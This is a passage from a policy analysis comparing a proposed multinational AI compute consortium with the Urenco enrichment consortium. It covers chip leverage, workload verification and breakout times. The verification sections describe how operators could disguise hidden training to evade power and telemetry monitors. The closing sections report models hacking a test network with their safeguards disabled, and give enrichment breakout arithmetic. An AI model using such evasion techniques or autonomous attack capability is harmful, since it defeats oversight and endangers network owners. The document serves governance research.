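Frequent renewal could strengthen joint consent, because partners who distrust the host can refuse to pay for the next chips until it accepts, say, more inspectors. It also means that a partner loses less by leaving. A government that leaves Urenco gives up its share of plants that may run for another twenty years, whereas a partner that leaves an AI consortium just before a renewal gives up chips that are already becoming outdated. Past spending therefore does little to hold an AI consortium together,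 and partners need to expect that the next cluster will be worth paying for.

If the host seized the cluster, its 10% share would also shrink to under 4% in one year unless it could buy more chips on its own. That would hurt a host that wanted to lead in AI for years, but it would matter little to one that only wanted to run an existing model for one operation. The seized chips would still do as much work as before, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer. The shrinking share may even prompt a host to act sooner, since it would gain most by seizing the cluster just after a large delivery. Partners could avoid creating such a moment by adding chips in small, regular batches.

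Whoever supplies those batches of chips gains leverage that no supplier has over an enrichment plant. If the consortium kept its 10% share through 2026 and 2027, about 85% of its computing power at the end of 2027 would come from chips less than two years old. Stopping deliveries would weaken a host's position within a year, while a country that left Urenco could run its existing centrifuges for decades. In this respect, the members of an AI consortium would depend on each other more than the members of its nuclear predecessor.

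Renewal gives leverage to the supplier, though, and the supplier may not side with the partners. If the United States hosted the cluster and American companies supplied the chips, renewal would give the host leverage over its partners. Renewal can restrain a host only if another partner controls a step in chip production that the host cannot quickly replace, and is willing to lose the sales. Because the chip industry is concentrated, a few countries could be in that position.

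The leverage would also weaken if the boom slowed. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, and doubts that the leading developers can keep multiplying their compute at the current rate unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Its latest sales data show some signs of a further slowdown, though these are not statistically significant. If world compute grew by a factor of only 1.5 a year, a host that started with 10% of it would still have 4.4% after two years, and its chips might keep working for most of a decade. A treaty meant to last decades should not rely on renewal alone to restrain the host.

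## Scarce enrichment capacity and plentiful computing power

A partner that leaves a consortium loses only what it cannot get elsewhere, so a partner with a good outside option has little to fear from expulsion. What partners can buy elsewhere therefore affects their mutual dependence more than how much they have spent together.

Very few organisations can enrich uranium on a large scale, but most countries can buy the fuel. AI has a similar split, because hardly anyone can make the best chips but most of the world can buy computing power. So it is only partly true that enrichment is scarce and computing power is plentiful, and that nuclear partners therefore need each other while AI partners would not.

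### Few enrichers, many buyers

Four companies have more than 99% of the world's enrichment capacity. The table gives figures from the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, in millions of SWU a year. The 2025 and 2030 figures are projections made in 2023. The 2030 total is probably too low, because it leaves out 2.5 million SWU that Orano, the French supplier, later decided to add.

| Supplier | Plants in | 2022 | 2025 | 2030 | Share in 2025 |
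|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosatom | Russia | 27.1 | 27.1 | 27.1 | 43% |
| Urenco | Britain, Germany, Netherlands, United States | 17.9 | 17.9 | 17.9 | 28% |
| CNNC | China | 8.9 | 10.0 | 17.0 | 16% |
| Orano | France | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 12% |
| Others | Japan, Brazil | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | under 1% |
| Total | | 61.5 | 62.9 | 70.3 | |

The association also lists small centrifuge plants in India, Pakistan and Iran, which brings the number of countries that enrich uranium to twelve. It leaves out North Korea, which also enriches uranium, and Iran's place on the list has been doubtful since the United States and Israel attacked its plants in 2025.

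Building a commercial enrichment plant is hard even for rich countries. Japan planned to install 1.5 million SWU of capacity at Rokkasho by 2022 but has installed only about 75,000 with its newer machines. In the United States, the company now called Centrus began building a 3.8 million SWU plant but largely halted work in 2009 while it looked for money. Urenco owns the only large plant operating in the country.

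A weapons programme needs far less enrichment capacity than a commercial fuel business. At about 5,000 SWU per bomb, Japan's 75,000 SWU a year would in principle be enough for 15 bombs annually, although it is a commercial disappointment. Entering the fuel business is much harder than making a first weapon, so a state that wants only the weapon has a better outside option than the table suggests.

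Countries that want only fuel have an easier choice. For years the enrichment industry had more capacity than it needed, partly because operators keep centrifuges spinning when demand falls, since stopping and restarting them is expensive. The spot price of enrichment fell from $160 per SWU in 2010 to $60 in March 2016, and was $92 in March 2022. A large reactor needs about 140,000 SWU a year, which would cost $13 million at the 2022 price and $28 million at $200 per SWU. Enrichment usually makes up about 5% of the cost of nuclear electricity.

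A country that loses its place in an enrichment consortium therefore need not shut down its power stations. Eurodif never delivered fuel to Iran, but Iran's reactor at Bushehr runs on Russian fuel. In 2007 Russia set up an international enrichment centre at Angarsk in Siberia, in which Kazakhstan, Armenia and Ukraine took shares. Ukraine has 15 reactors, and from 2012 the centre supplied it with 60,000 SWU a year, less than half of what one large reactor uses.

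Replacing a large enough supplier can still take years. The United States has banned imports of Russian enriched uranium, with waivers until 2028. Sobalvarro (2025) estimates that doing without Russia leaves a gap of about 25%, which Urenco and Orano could partly fill as they expand. American reactors need about 15 million SWU a year, according to Power Magazine, and Urenco's New Mexico plant produces about 4.3 million.

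Urenco's partners could not easily replace their ability to enrich uranium or other countries' acceptance that they may do so. Few suppliers sell centrifuges, and the main one that does is Russia, whose machines provide about 1.5 million SWU of China's enrichment capacity. The partners therefore have a technological and political reason to stay together, which would remain even if enriched uranium were cheap.

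### Where the AI chips are

Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, assuming that chips take three months to go into service. If they take six months, the estimate falls to about 12 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

Abecassis and colleagues put the United States' share of world compute in 2025 at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. Their chart covers only about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, roughly 7% of what the industry had sold by the end of that year, so these shares probably describe a sample of large machines.

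Newer figures are based on customs records, which can be used to track advanced AI chips because companies package nearly all of them in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes for itself. The American lead is growing, with the US share of new compute reaching 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), who draws on the same research in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

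The rest of the world, including the European Union, Japan and the Gulf states, shares the remaining 18%. Bridge powers control less than that, because American companies own many data centres abroad. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter.

AI developers can use chips without owning them. OpenAI owns very few of the chips it uses, and Anthropic also rents most of its computing power from cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest was for rent, so a partner expelled from a jointly owned cluster can try to rent computing power instead of building its own cluster.

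No single site dominates the market either. Amazon's campus in Indiana, one of the largest, had about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 3% of the compute then running. By comparison, Orano's plant in southern France has 12% of the world's enrichment capacity. The largest AI site is now SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. According to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), three of the more than 60 very large AI data centres running or under construction in July 2026 were in China.

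### How large a share would make exclusion hurt

Suppose a consortium had a tenth of the compute running at the end of 2025, or 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and divided it equally among five partners. A partner that lost its place would need 320,000 H100s from elsewhere. At $2.35 an hour each, the price of a one-year contract in March 2026, renting them would cost about $6.6 billion a year. The partner would also stop paying its share of the consortium's bill, so its net loss would be smaller.

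Deals of this size do happen: Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The market was tight, with rental prices up by around 30% in 2026, so an expelled partner might have to wait or pay more. A government could tolerate the delay or the higher price if it had something important to gain.

Exclusion from a consortium would hurt a partner more if other sellers had no spare capacity or refused to sell. Even if the consortium held 30% of world compute, outsiders would have more than twice as much. If the consortium's share rose to somewhere above half, other sellers would probably struggle to supply a large expelled partner quickly. But countries outside the United States have taken only 28% of the compute added since 2022, so a consortium could reach half only with American participation.

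If the United States joined and brought its companies' clusters, exclusion would be a serious threat to every member except the United States. The other members would contribute a small part of the compute and could not easily replace the American part, while the United States could carry on without them. It would also be the most likely host. A consortium large enough to make exclusion a serious threat would therefore depend on the member that joint ownership most needed to restrain.

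A smaller consortium could still keep its members by building a better model than anyone else would sell them. To compete at the frontier, it might need around 10% of world compute, judging by OpenAI's share of 10 to 15% at the end of 2025. Europe's planned gigafactories would fall well short. Five sites with 100,000 chips each, at four H100-equivalents per chip, would have two million H100-equivalents, or about 1.4% of the projected world stock at the end of 2027. Abecassis and colleagues reply that clever design can make up some of the difference, and cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which came close to the frontier with less spending.

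The partners' distrust of American and Chinese suppliers may hold them together better than the size of their cluster does. A partner that expects Washington to cut off service has a poor alternative to the cluster, even when OpenAI and Google are willing to sell. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* similarly argues that foreign companies and governments will hesitate to restrict a continent's access if it owns a meaningful share of world compute. Such ownership may deter outsiders, but it doesn't protect a European partner from the European country that hosts the chips. If relations with Washington improved, the partners would also need one another less.

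### The scarcity in chip-making

The best argument that AI is the scarcer technology is Belfield's point that many steps in making AI chips depend on far fewer companies than any controlled nuclear item does. The comparison is a little unfair to the nuclear side, because a company that supplies one controlled component is still far from being able to enrich uranium. But chipmaking is also more concentrated than enrichment itself. Four companies enrich nearly all the world's uranium, whereas one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. Chips designed by Nvidia provide more than 60% of the compute. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest chip patterns.

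China's experience suggests that even a determined state cannot quickly break this concentration. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and says that figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips. The concentration may eventually end, but a host that seized a cluster would need replacement chips much sooner.

The owners of an AI cluster do not have this advantage, however. Urenco owns the scarce technology, its centrifuges, and sells a service that customers can buy elsewhere. An AI consortium would buy its chips from the few companies that supply them, and others can buy the same equipment. An expelled partner could buy chips from Nvidia or rent them from a cloud company. To match Urenco's position in enrichment, governments would have to own chip factories jointly, or at least include the countries that control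 them and agree in advance to refuse chips to a partner that broke the rules.

### Making computing power scarce on purpose

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These restrictions are a test of whether a government can make computing power scarce for another country, and they have had a visible effect. China reportedly has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, partly because it relies on weaker chips.

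Chinese companies' computing power still grew nearly fivefold, from about 244,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2024 to 1.16 million at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. At its average pace since 2022, world compute grows about elevenfold in two years, so export controls seem to have slowed China relative to everyone else without stopping its growth.

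Smuggling made up some of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports a gap in customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with smuggling but does not establish what was shipped.

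Chinese developers had a simpler way to get round the controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule covers the use of chips as well as their shipment. This matters for an AI consortium because an expelled partner would probably rent computing power before it tried to build its own.

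Moonshot, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, expects that losing all its overseas computing power would double the time between its major releases to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot may have reasons to exaggerate that forecast. The rule is also only weeks old, so it is too early to know how many computing providers will obey it or how many customers will use other companies to conceal their identity.

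If the forecast is right, a strong developer that lost its rented chips would progress at half the pace but stay in business. Even that threat depended on American control over chip sales around the world, which a consortium expelling a partner would not have by itself. The partner would face scarcity only if Washington and the chip-making countries treated it as they treat China, and they would be very unlikely to do so if the partner were the United States.

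### What outsiders can already run

An expelled partner may not need a frontier model if a free one is nearly as good. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues put these open-weight models more than six months behind the best closed ones overall, but added that some nearly matched closed models in certain capabilities after only three months.

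Even models behind the frontier can do things that governments care about. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 attacked six versions of Firefox. The model studied security patches that had not yet reached users, identified the flaws they fixed, and built working attacks for about $1,000 per version. A state outside every consortium could run the same model on its own chips.

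The threat of exclusion is strongest for partners that want the shared model for intelligence or military work. A lag of a few months could matter a great deal in a contest between hackers, where one side may need to find a flaw before the other repairs it. The threat is weak for partners that want ordinary economic benefits, such as software for a tax office, because the same lag would matter little to them.

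Abecassis and colleagues warn against relying on open models because licences can forbid military use, as Meta's Llama licence mostly does, and governments may stop developers from releasing weights once models become dangerous enough. A state that had just broken a treaty would probably ignore the licence. Government limits on releases are a more serious concern, although a year after the warning the public could still download a model able to attack a browser with over 200 million users.

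The supply of open models also depends on the chips available to the companies that make them. If the November rule slows Moonshot and other Chinese developers as much as Moonshot fears, the free alternative will fall further behind, and a place in a consortium will be worth more to countries without their own frontier developer.

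## Telling permitted use from forbidden use

Partners who stay in a consortium still need to know what the others are doing with the shared machines. Joint consent and shared presence both depend on telling forbidden work from permitted work.

### Three levels of dual use

A facility, a product or a single job is dual-use if it can serve both permitted and forbidden ends. A shared AI cluster is dual-use, and so is its nuclear counterpart, an enrichment plant, whose centrifuges can make either reactor fuel or weapons material. The contrast that critics in Hatz's review draw between general-purpose AI and nuclear weapons therefore doesn't apply to the facilities.

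A trained model is also harder to classify as permitted or forbidden than enriched uranium. Uranium enriched to 4% can fuel a power station, but whatever its owner intends, it cannot be used in a nuclear bomb without further enrichment. A model's weights may need no further processing before they are misused. Their owner can use the same file to help design a drug, write propaganda, find a way into a hospital's network or search surveillance records.

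The third level is the single run, meaning one batch of uranium or one job on the chips. Inspectors can measure a batch's enrichment level, but an AI job can stay ambiguous even to someone who reads all of it. For example, the open-weight model that attacked Firefox began by studying security patches, and an engineer checking those patches for mistakes would do much the same.

CERN hardly faces this problem because its colliders produce little of direct military use. Its founders wrote into its convention that it would have "no concern with work for military requirements", and its members have never had to develop a way to catch a partner who breaks that promise.

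### The mark that enrichment leaves

Inspectors at an enrichment plant can check one number, the share of U-235 in the uranium. Ordinary reactor fuel has at most 5%, while weapons designers want 90%. The IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched from 20%. Many research reactors use fuel just under that threshold, and a heavier, cruder bomb could use uranium enriched to well below 90%.

Much of the evidence comes from swipe sampling, in which an inspector wipes a pipe or wall with a small cotton cloth and sends the cloth to a laboratory. Enrichment plants leak minute traces of gas, which react with moisture in the air and settle as particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The laboratory uses a mass spectrometer to measure the isotopes in individual particles. Each particle preserves the enrichment level of the gas that escaped, so even a brief run above the declared level can leave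 evidence. The analysis can take weeks, which leaves partners less time to respond.

In January 2023, IAEA inspectors took samples at Iran's Fordow plant and found particles enriched to 83.7%, although Iran had declared production only up to 60%. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations. Twenty years earlier, inspectors had found highly enriched particles at other Iranian sites, and the IAEA later judged that most had probably arrived on imported second-hand equipment.

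A swipe sample shows uranium's enrichment level but not its origin or purpose. Even uranium enriched to 93% does not prove that someone wants a bomb, since British submarines use it as fuel. An enrichment limit still works because partners can forbid production above a certain level without agreeing about anyone's intentions.

The nearest AI equivalent is testing what a model can do. A tester might find that a model can break into a well-defended network. But the network's defenders want the same ability, so the result does not separate permitted models from forbidden ones as neatly as 5% enrichment separates reactor fuel from weapons material. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also judged that the science of such tests was still at an early stage.

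### Three jobs on one cluster

Cloud companies already collect much of the evidence an inspector would want. They record chip time for billing, and power use and network traffic for maintenance, but they normally cannot inspect their customers' code or data (Heim, Fist and colleagues, *Governing Through the Cloud*, 2024).

The table below applies these kinds of evidence to three jobs. The first is a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size above which developers had to report to the US government between October 2023 and January 2025. The second is a fine-tune, or extra training on a small specialised dataset, here a billion tokens (word fragments) of police records. The third answers a million requests of 2,000 tokens each, counting question and answer.

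| Evidence | Large training run | Fine-tune on police records | A million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw | A steady rhythm for weeks | A similar rhythm, but brief | An irregular load |
| Network traffic | Heavy between chips, little to the outside | The same, on fewer machines | Short messages in and out |
| Chip-hours | About 70 million | About 300 | About 200 to 800 |
| Code | The model's design and training method | That someone is adapting an existing model | Which model is running |
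| Data and logs | What the model learned from | That the records come from the police | The questions, the answers and the account names |
| Still hidden | What people will use the model for | Whom the police want to find | Who is behind an account, and what they do with the answers |

The chip-hours are for a chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in training and 10 to 40% when answering requests. The two smaller jobs use a model with 70 billion weights. On a cluster of 100,000 such chips, the training run would take about a month. The fine-tune would use the equivalent of ten seconds of the whole cluster's time, and the requests less than half a minute.

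Partners' engineers would almost certainly notice a job that filled the cluster for a month. They could tell that the host was training a large model, but not what it planned to do with the model afterwards.

The training data for a fine-tune reveal more about its purpose than the chips do. Anyone with permission to read the files would recognise police records, for example. But a model trained on those records to connect names, addresses and associates could help find missing children or the government's critics, and the files would look the same in both cases.

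The million requests are the hardest to judge. A question about football and a question about breaking into a bank load the chips in much the same way, so the difference appears only in the logs. Even the logs may not be enough to identify a propaganda campaign, because the text is ordinary persuasive writing and the telltale sign, someone posting it under hundreds of false names, occurs outside the cluster.

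### What recent tests can distinguish

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the inspector's task into checking that declared jobs are what the operator claims and checking that there are no undeclared ones. They describe six ways of doing this, including security features inside the chips, devices that record network traffic, power sensors and whistleblower programmes. They expect states to be able to circumvent the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them.

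In experiments in 2026, researchers have mostly tried to distinguish training from inference. This is possible because training also adjusts the model's weights, and that extra work changes a chip's power use.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine built-in measurements from Nvidia chips once a second, including temperature, power and memory use. Across nine kinds of chip, their software correctly distinguished training from other work 98.2% of the time. They then tried to disguise training, as an operator who had studied the detector might. Against the hardest disguises, which were new to the detector, it was right 43 to 87% of the time. An operator who controls the chips could also falsify the readings, so the method needs hardware that prevents this.

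An outside sensor avoids that weakness. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. In their hardest case, the operator trained only a small set of added weights and mixed the updates with ordinary requests. Their detector caught 48 to 88% of this training, and at least 98% once they added a rule to detect the short dip in power during each update. The four disguises they tried slowed training by 28 to 69%.

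It may be possible to detect training from outside the building. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, roughly once a second, so the whole site's power use rises and falls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* and detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes. With the best disguise they found, 13% of runs still escaped detection after a full day, but in a small-scale test, training an equally good model with that disguise took 93% more computing. Nobody has yet repeated these results at a real data centre.

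However, a consortium would want its cluster to do both training and inference, so telling them apart would catch few forbidden uses. Telling declared work from everything else would be more useful. Kimpson (2026) tried this on a single H200 in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recording the chip's electric current during permitted work and then flagging anything that looked different. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained hidden training. In a separate trial, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, with one false alarm in almost nine hours.

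Those are impressive results for a model of 168 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. But the operator can cheat while the inspector makes the initial recording. Adding ninety seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level was enough to hide one kind of secret training completely. Inspectors would therefore have to control the chip while recording it.

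An alarm in this system means only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in an IAEA inspection, which starts an investigation but does not prove a violation. IAEA inspectors can then measure the enrichment level at a suspicious centrifuge cascade. But an unexplained AI job has no comparable measurement, so inspectors would need to read the code and the data.

### Customers' secrets

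Companies renting the cluster would object to inspectors reading their prompts, files and code, and so would governments. Centrifuge operators also have secrets, but inspectors can sample the uranium without learning how to build the machine. In 1983 the countries with centrifuge technology agreed on short-notice visits to the cascade halls, partly to protect those secrets. With AI, the evidence of purpose is in the same material that customers want to keep private.

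Rahman and Tajdari's method protects privacy because it reads no code, weights or training data, but for the same reason it cannot show what a computation is for. More intrusive checks carry a different risk. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) warn in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that some ways of verifying AI work could allow far-reaching monitoring and control of chips. In a consortium, such methods might let the host read its partners' requests.

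Technical compromises exist on paper. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records a cluster's traffic so that inspectors can check it later. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning a sample of declared jobs in a small data centre that all sides trust. Some chips can keep code and data encrypted while processing them and issue a signed statement of what they ran. Each of these methods could show that the host ran the model it declared, but none could show the host's purpose in running it.

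A filter could scan every request inside the encrypted area and send only the suspicious ones to reviewers. If 100 requests in a million are forbidden, and the filter catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the innocent ones, reviewers would get about 10,000 innocent requests along with the 90. They would still have to read private material, and users could evade the filter by splitting a forbidden task into requests that look harmless.

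Intelligence services would probably resist monitoring the most, because a partner that reads their requests learns what they are looking for. The other partners also have the most reason to monitor them.

### Limiting quantities or users instead

Enrichment rules limit how far uranium may be enriched, whatever the motive, and one reply is that AI rules should also limit a measurable quantity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits on the scale of training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power suits such rules because it is easy to measure, report and verify.

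Measuring it is harder when the operator wants to cheat. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work would remain possible even with a perfect power meter. The energy needed for each operation varies with the number format and the data, so an operator can use less energy on the declared work and use the rest for something else. On Nvidia A100 chips, the hidden work could in the worst case exceed the machine's full capacity in the declared format. With the most extra restrictions, including the right to rerun declared jobs, the maximum hidden work fell to 5.9% of capacity.

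That would be enough to stop a host from secretly training a rival to the shared model, but not to stop small jobs. On the 100,000-chip cluster, 5.9% of capacity is enough to run about 20 of the police fine-tunes every hour. Partners with their own staff and access to billing records could do better than a power meter, but they would still need to account for almost every chip-hour.

A stricter limit would not help much, because in AI the harm depends only loosely on the amount of computing. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, define a compute threshold as the quantity above which a violation becomes possible. Enriched uranium has such a threshold for making a bomb, but misusing a finished model may take only a few chip-hours, and a limit that low would forbid nearly all useful work. Baker and colleagues leave small jobs out of their scheme, though they concede that running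 a frontier model may be dangerous even on a small scale. Sastry and colleagues say that specialised military AI may need other controls.

Partners could instead limit who uses the cluster, for example by giving accounts to named ministries and companies but refusing one to the host's intelligence service. Checking identities is practical when there are only a few large customers, and a new account would be a clear change of use that partners could veto. But the intelligence service could send its requests through the health ministry's account. The rule also wouldn't stop a permitted user from using the cluster for a forbidden purpose. For example, a police force might use it to search for missing children and later to track journalists.

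The strictest option is to allow only jobs on an agreed list. The partners would debate each job's purpose once, when they approved it, and inspectors would then only have to check for departures from the list. This could work for a cluster that trains one shared model or runs a few fixed programs. It would be much harder for one that rents chips to thousands of companies whose work changes daily. Without paying customers, though, the consortium would lose much of the economic justification that the IAEA's expert group thought a multinational plant needs.

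## How fast a seized facility could be misused

Detecting forbidden work helps the partners only if they can also decide what to do and act within the breakout time. They notice an open seizure almost immediately, so they have nearly all of that time to decide and act.

If the host seized a large enrichment plant, its partners would have less time to respond than most people assume, and most of that time would come from work the host has to do outside the plant. They would have even less time if the host seized an AI cluster and only wanted to run a model that was already there.

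### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA plans its inspections around the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. The IAEA's current Safeguards Glossary (2022) sets this at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium. Both figures allow for material lost in making the bomb.

The glossary also gives estimated conversion times, the time a state would need to turn each kind of material into finished metal parts for a weapon. Its 2001 edition lists the IAEA's timeliness goals, which are targets for how quickly inspectors should notice that a significant quantity has gone missing.

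| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as a pure chemical compound | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20%, including natural uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. The IAEA assumes that the state has already built the necessary factories, tested the process with a substitute metal, and made all the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. It also leaves transport and final assembly out of the estimates. The IAEA may accept slower detection in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear work, including most of the countries likely to host a consortium.

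The one-year goal is poorly suited to enrichment plants. It is reasonable for a country that has reactor fuel but no easy way to enrich it further. A Urenco plant, however, has the uranium and the centrifuges in the same building. Goldston, Walker and Glaser, in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, call commercial-scale plants a "substantial challenge" to timely detection.

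### Nine hours of enrichment

To work out how long a plant would need, physicists use a value function, which measures how well sorted a mixture of two isotopes is. If *x* is the share of U-235, then

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The value is zero for an even mixture and rises as the mixture gets purer in either direction. Separative work is the value of everything that leaves the plant minus the value of what went in:

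SWU = P × V(product) + W × V(waste) − F × V(feed)

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed. Suppose a host wants 1 kg of uranium at 90%, starts from natural uranium at 0.711%, and leaves 0.3% in the waste. To supply enough U-235 it has to feed in about 218 kg, and 217 kg comes out as waste. The separative work is then

1 × 1.758 + 217.2 × 5.771 − 218.2 × 4.869 ≈ 193 SWU

A significant quantity is 25 kg of contained U-235, so the host needs 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, which takes roughly 5,400 SWU.

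A host that started with fuel-grade uranium, enriched to 4%, would need only about 1,800 SWU more, because about two-thirds of the enrichment work would already be done. It would need about 670 kg of this uranium, roughly a fortieth of what one large reactor uses in a year.

Urenco's plant at Almelo can do about 580 SWU an hour, so in theory it could produce a significant quantity from natural uranium in a little over nine hours, or from 4% uranium in about three. With only a fiftieth of that capacity, the host could produce the same amount from 4% uranium in about a week.

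A plant that needed a full year to do this from natural uranium would have a capacity of only 5,400 SWU a year, which is too small for any commercial consortium. The large capacity that makes a shared plant economical also removes most of the delay that enrichment itself would provide.

### What slows the host down

Real plants could not do this in nine hours. Commercial cascades are built to enrich uranium to about 5%, and the gas will not reach 90% in one pass. Operators could send the gas through the same cascades repeatedly or connect cascades to one another, and Glaser (2008) simulated both methods in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*. Either way, they would have to interrupt normal production and change how the plant works. They would also have to handle the product in much smaller batches, because enough highly enriched uranium in one place can start an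 accidental chain reaction. These steps would probably add days or weeks.

The plant produces a gas, which the host must convert into metal. The IAEA estimates that this takes one to three weeks if a suitable factory is ready. The host must then assemble a weapon, which could take far longer than all the earlier steps if it has never designed one.

The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's enrichment to 3.67% and restricted its enrichment capacity. For at least ten years, these limits would have kept Iran at least a year away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). After the deal broke down, Iran built up a stock of uranium enriched to 60%, which has already had about 98% of the separative work needed to reach 90%. By March 2022, a State Department official put the time needed for one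 bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium at as little as one week. In May 2025, the US Defense Intelligence Agency put it at "probably less than one week", according to the same report.

Iran would have needed much longer to build a weapon than to make the material for it. The Arms Control Association estimates that before June 2025 Iran could have made enough material for several bombs within a week, and could likely have built warheads within six months. Before the war that month, American intelligence agencies estimated that the whole process would take nine months, and after it they raised the estimate to a year. Slattery, Landay and Banco (2026) reported in *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say*, citing unnamed officials, that the estimate had not changed by May 2026.

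Enrichment accounted for about one week of those nine months. Nearly all the response time came from conversion and weapon-building, which happen in other buildings that a consortium neither owns nor staffs. A host with a secret weapons workshop could do much of that work before seizing the shared plant, leaving its partners a few weeks to respond. Britain and France already have weapons workshops, but they also already have nuclear weapons.

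Iran also spent more than three years about a week away from having enough material for a bomb, without producing it. A short breakout time means a host could misuse a facility quickly, but it is weak evidence that the host will. Governments can tolerate a short breakout time for years if they think the penalties for misuse are strong enough.

### Running the model that is already there

A fair estimate for AI assumes, as the IAEA does for nuclear material, that the host has prepared everything it can in advance. A cluster that serves a finished model needs no further step comparable to enrichment. The weights are loaded and the chips are running, so after a seizure the host only has to change who may send requests and switch off any filters, which might take minutes or hours.

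The potential harm depends on the model, and the best recent evidence comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practice attacks. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, uses them to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack without help. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates a well-protected company, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

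In December 2026 the AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into this network in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, failed every time. The times and costs come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), which also reports that the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the test network.

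The test was easier than a real attack, partly because no security team was watching and a setup error gave the model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Real systems are still harder. In tests on real software and hardware described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard and none of those rated elite.

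The testers had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards. This is the right test condition for a seizure, because a host that controls the cluster can disable them too, but the result does not show what a member of the public could do.

Cost would hardly limit such a host. A median run cost about $11 an hour, enough to rent four or five H100s in March 2026. If OpenAI's prices cover its costs, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could run more than 20,000 of these attacks at once. The host would run out of useful targets, or people to exploit the results, long before it ran out of chips.

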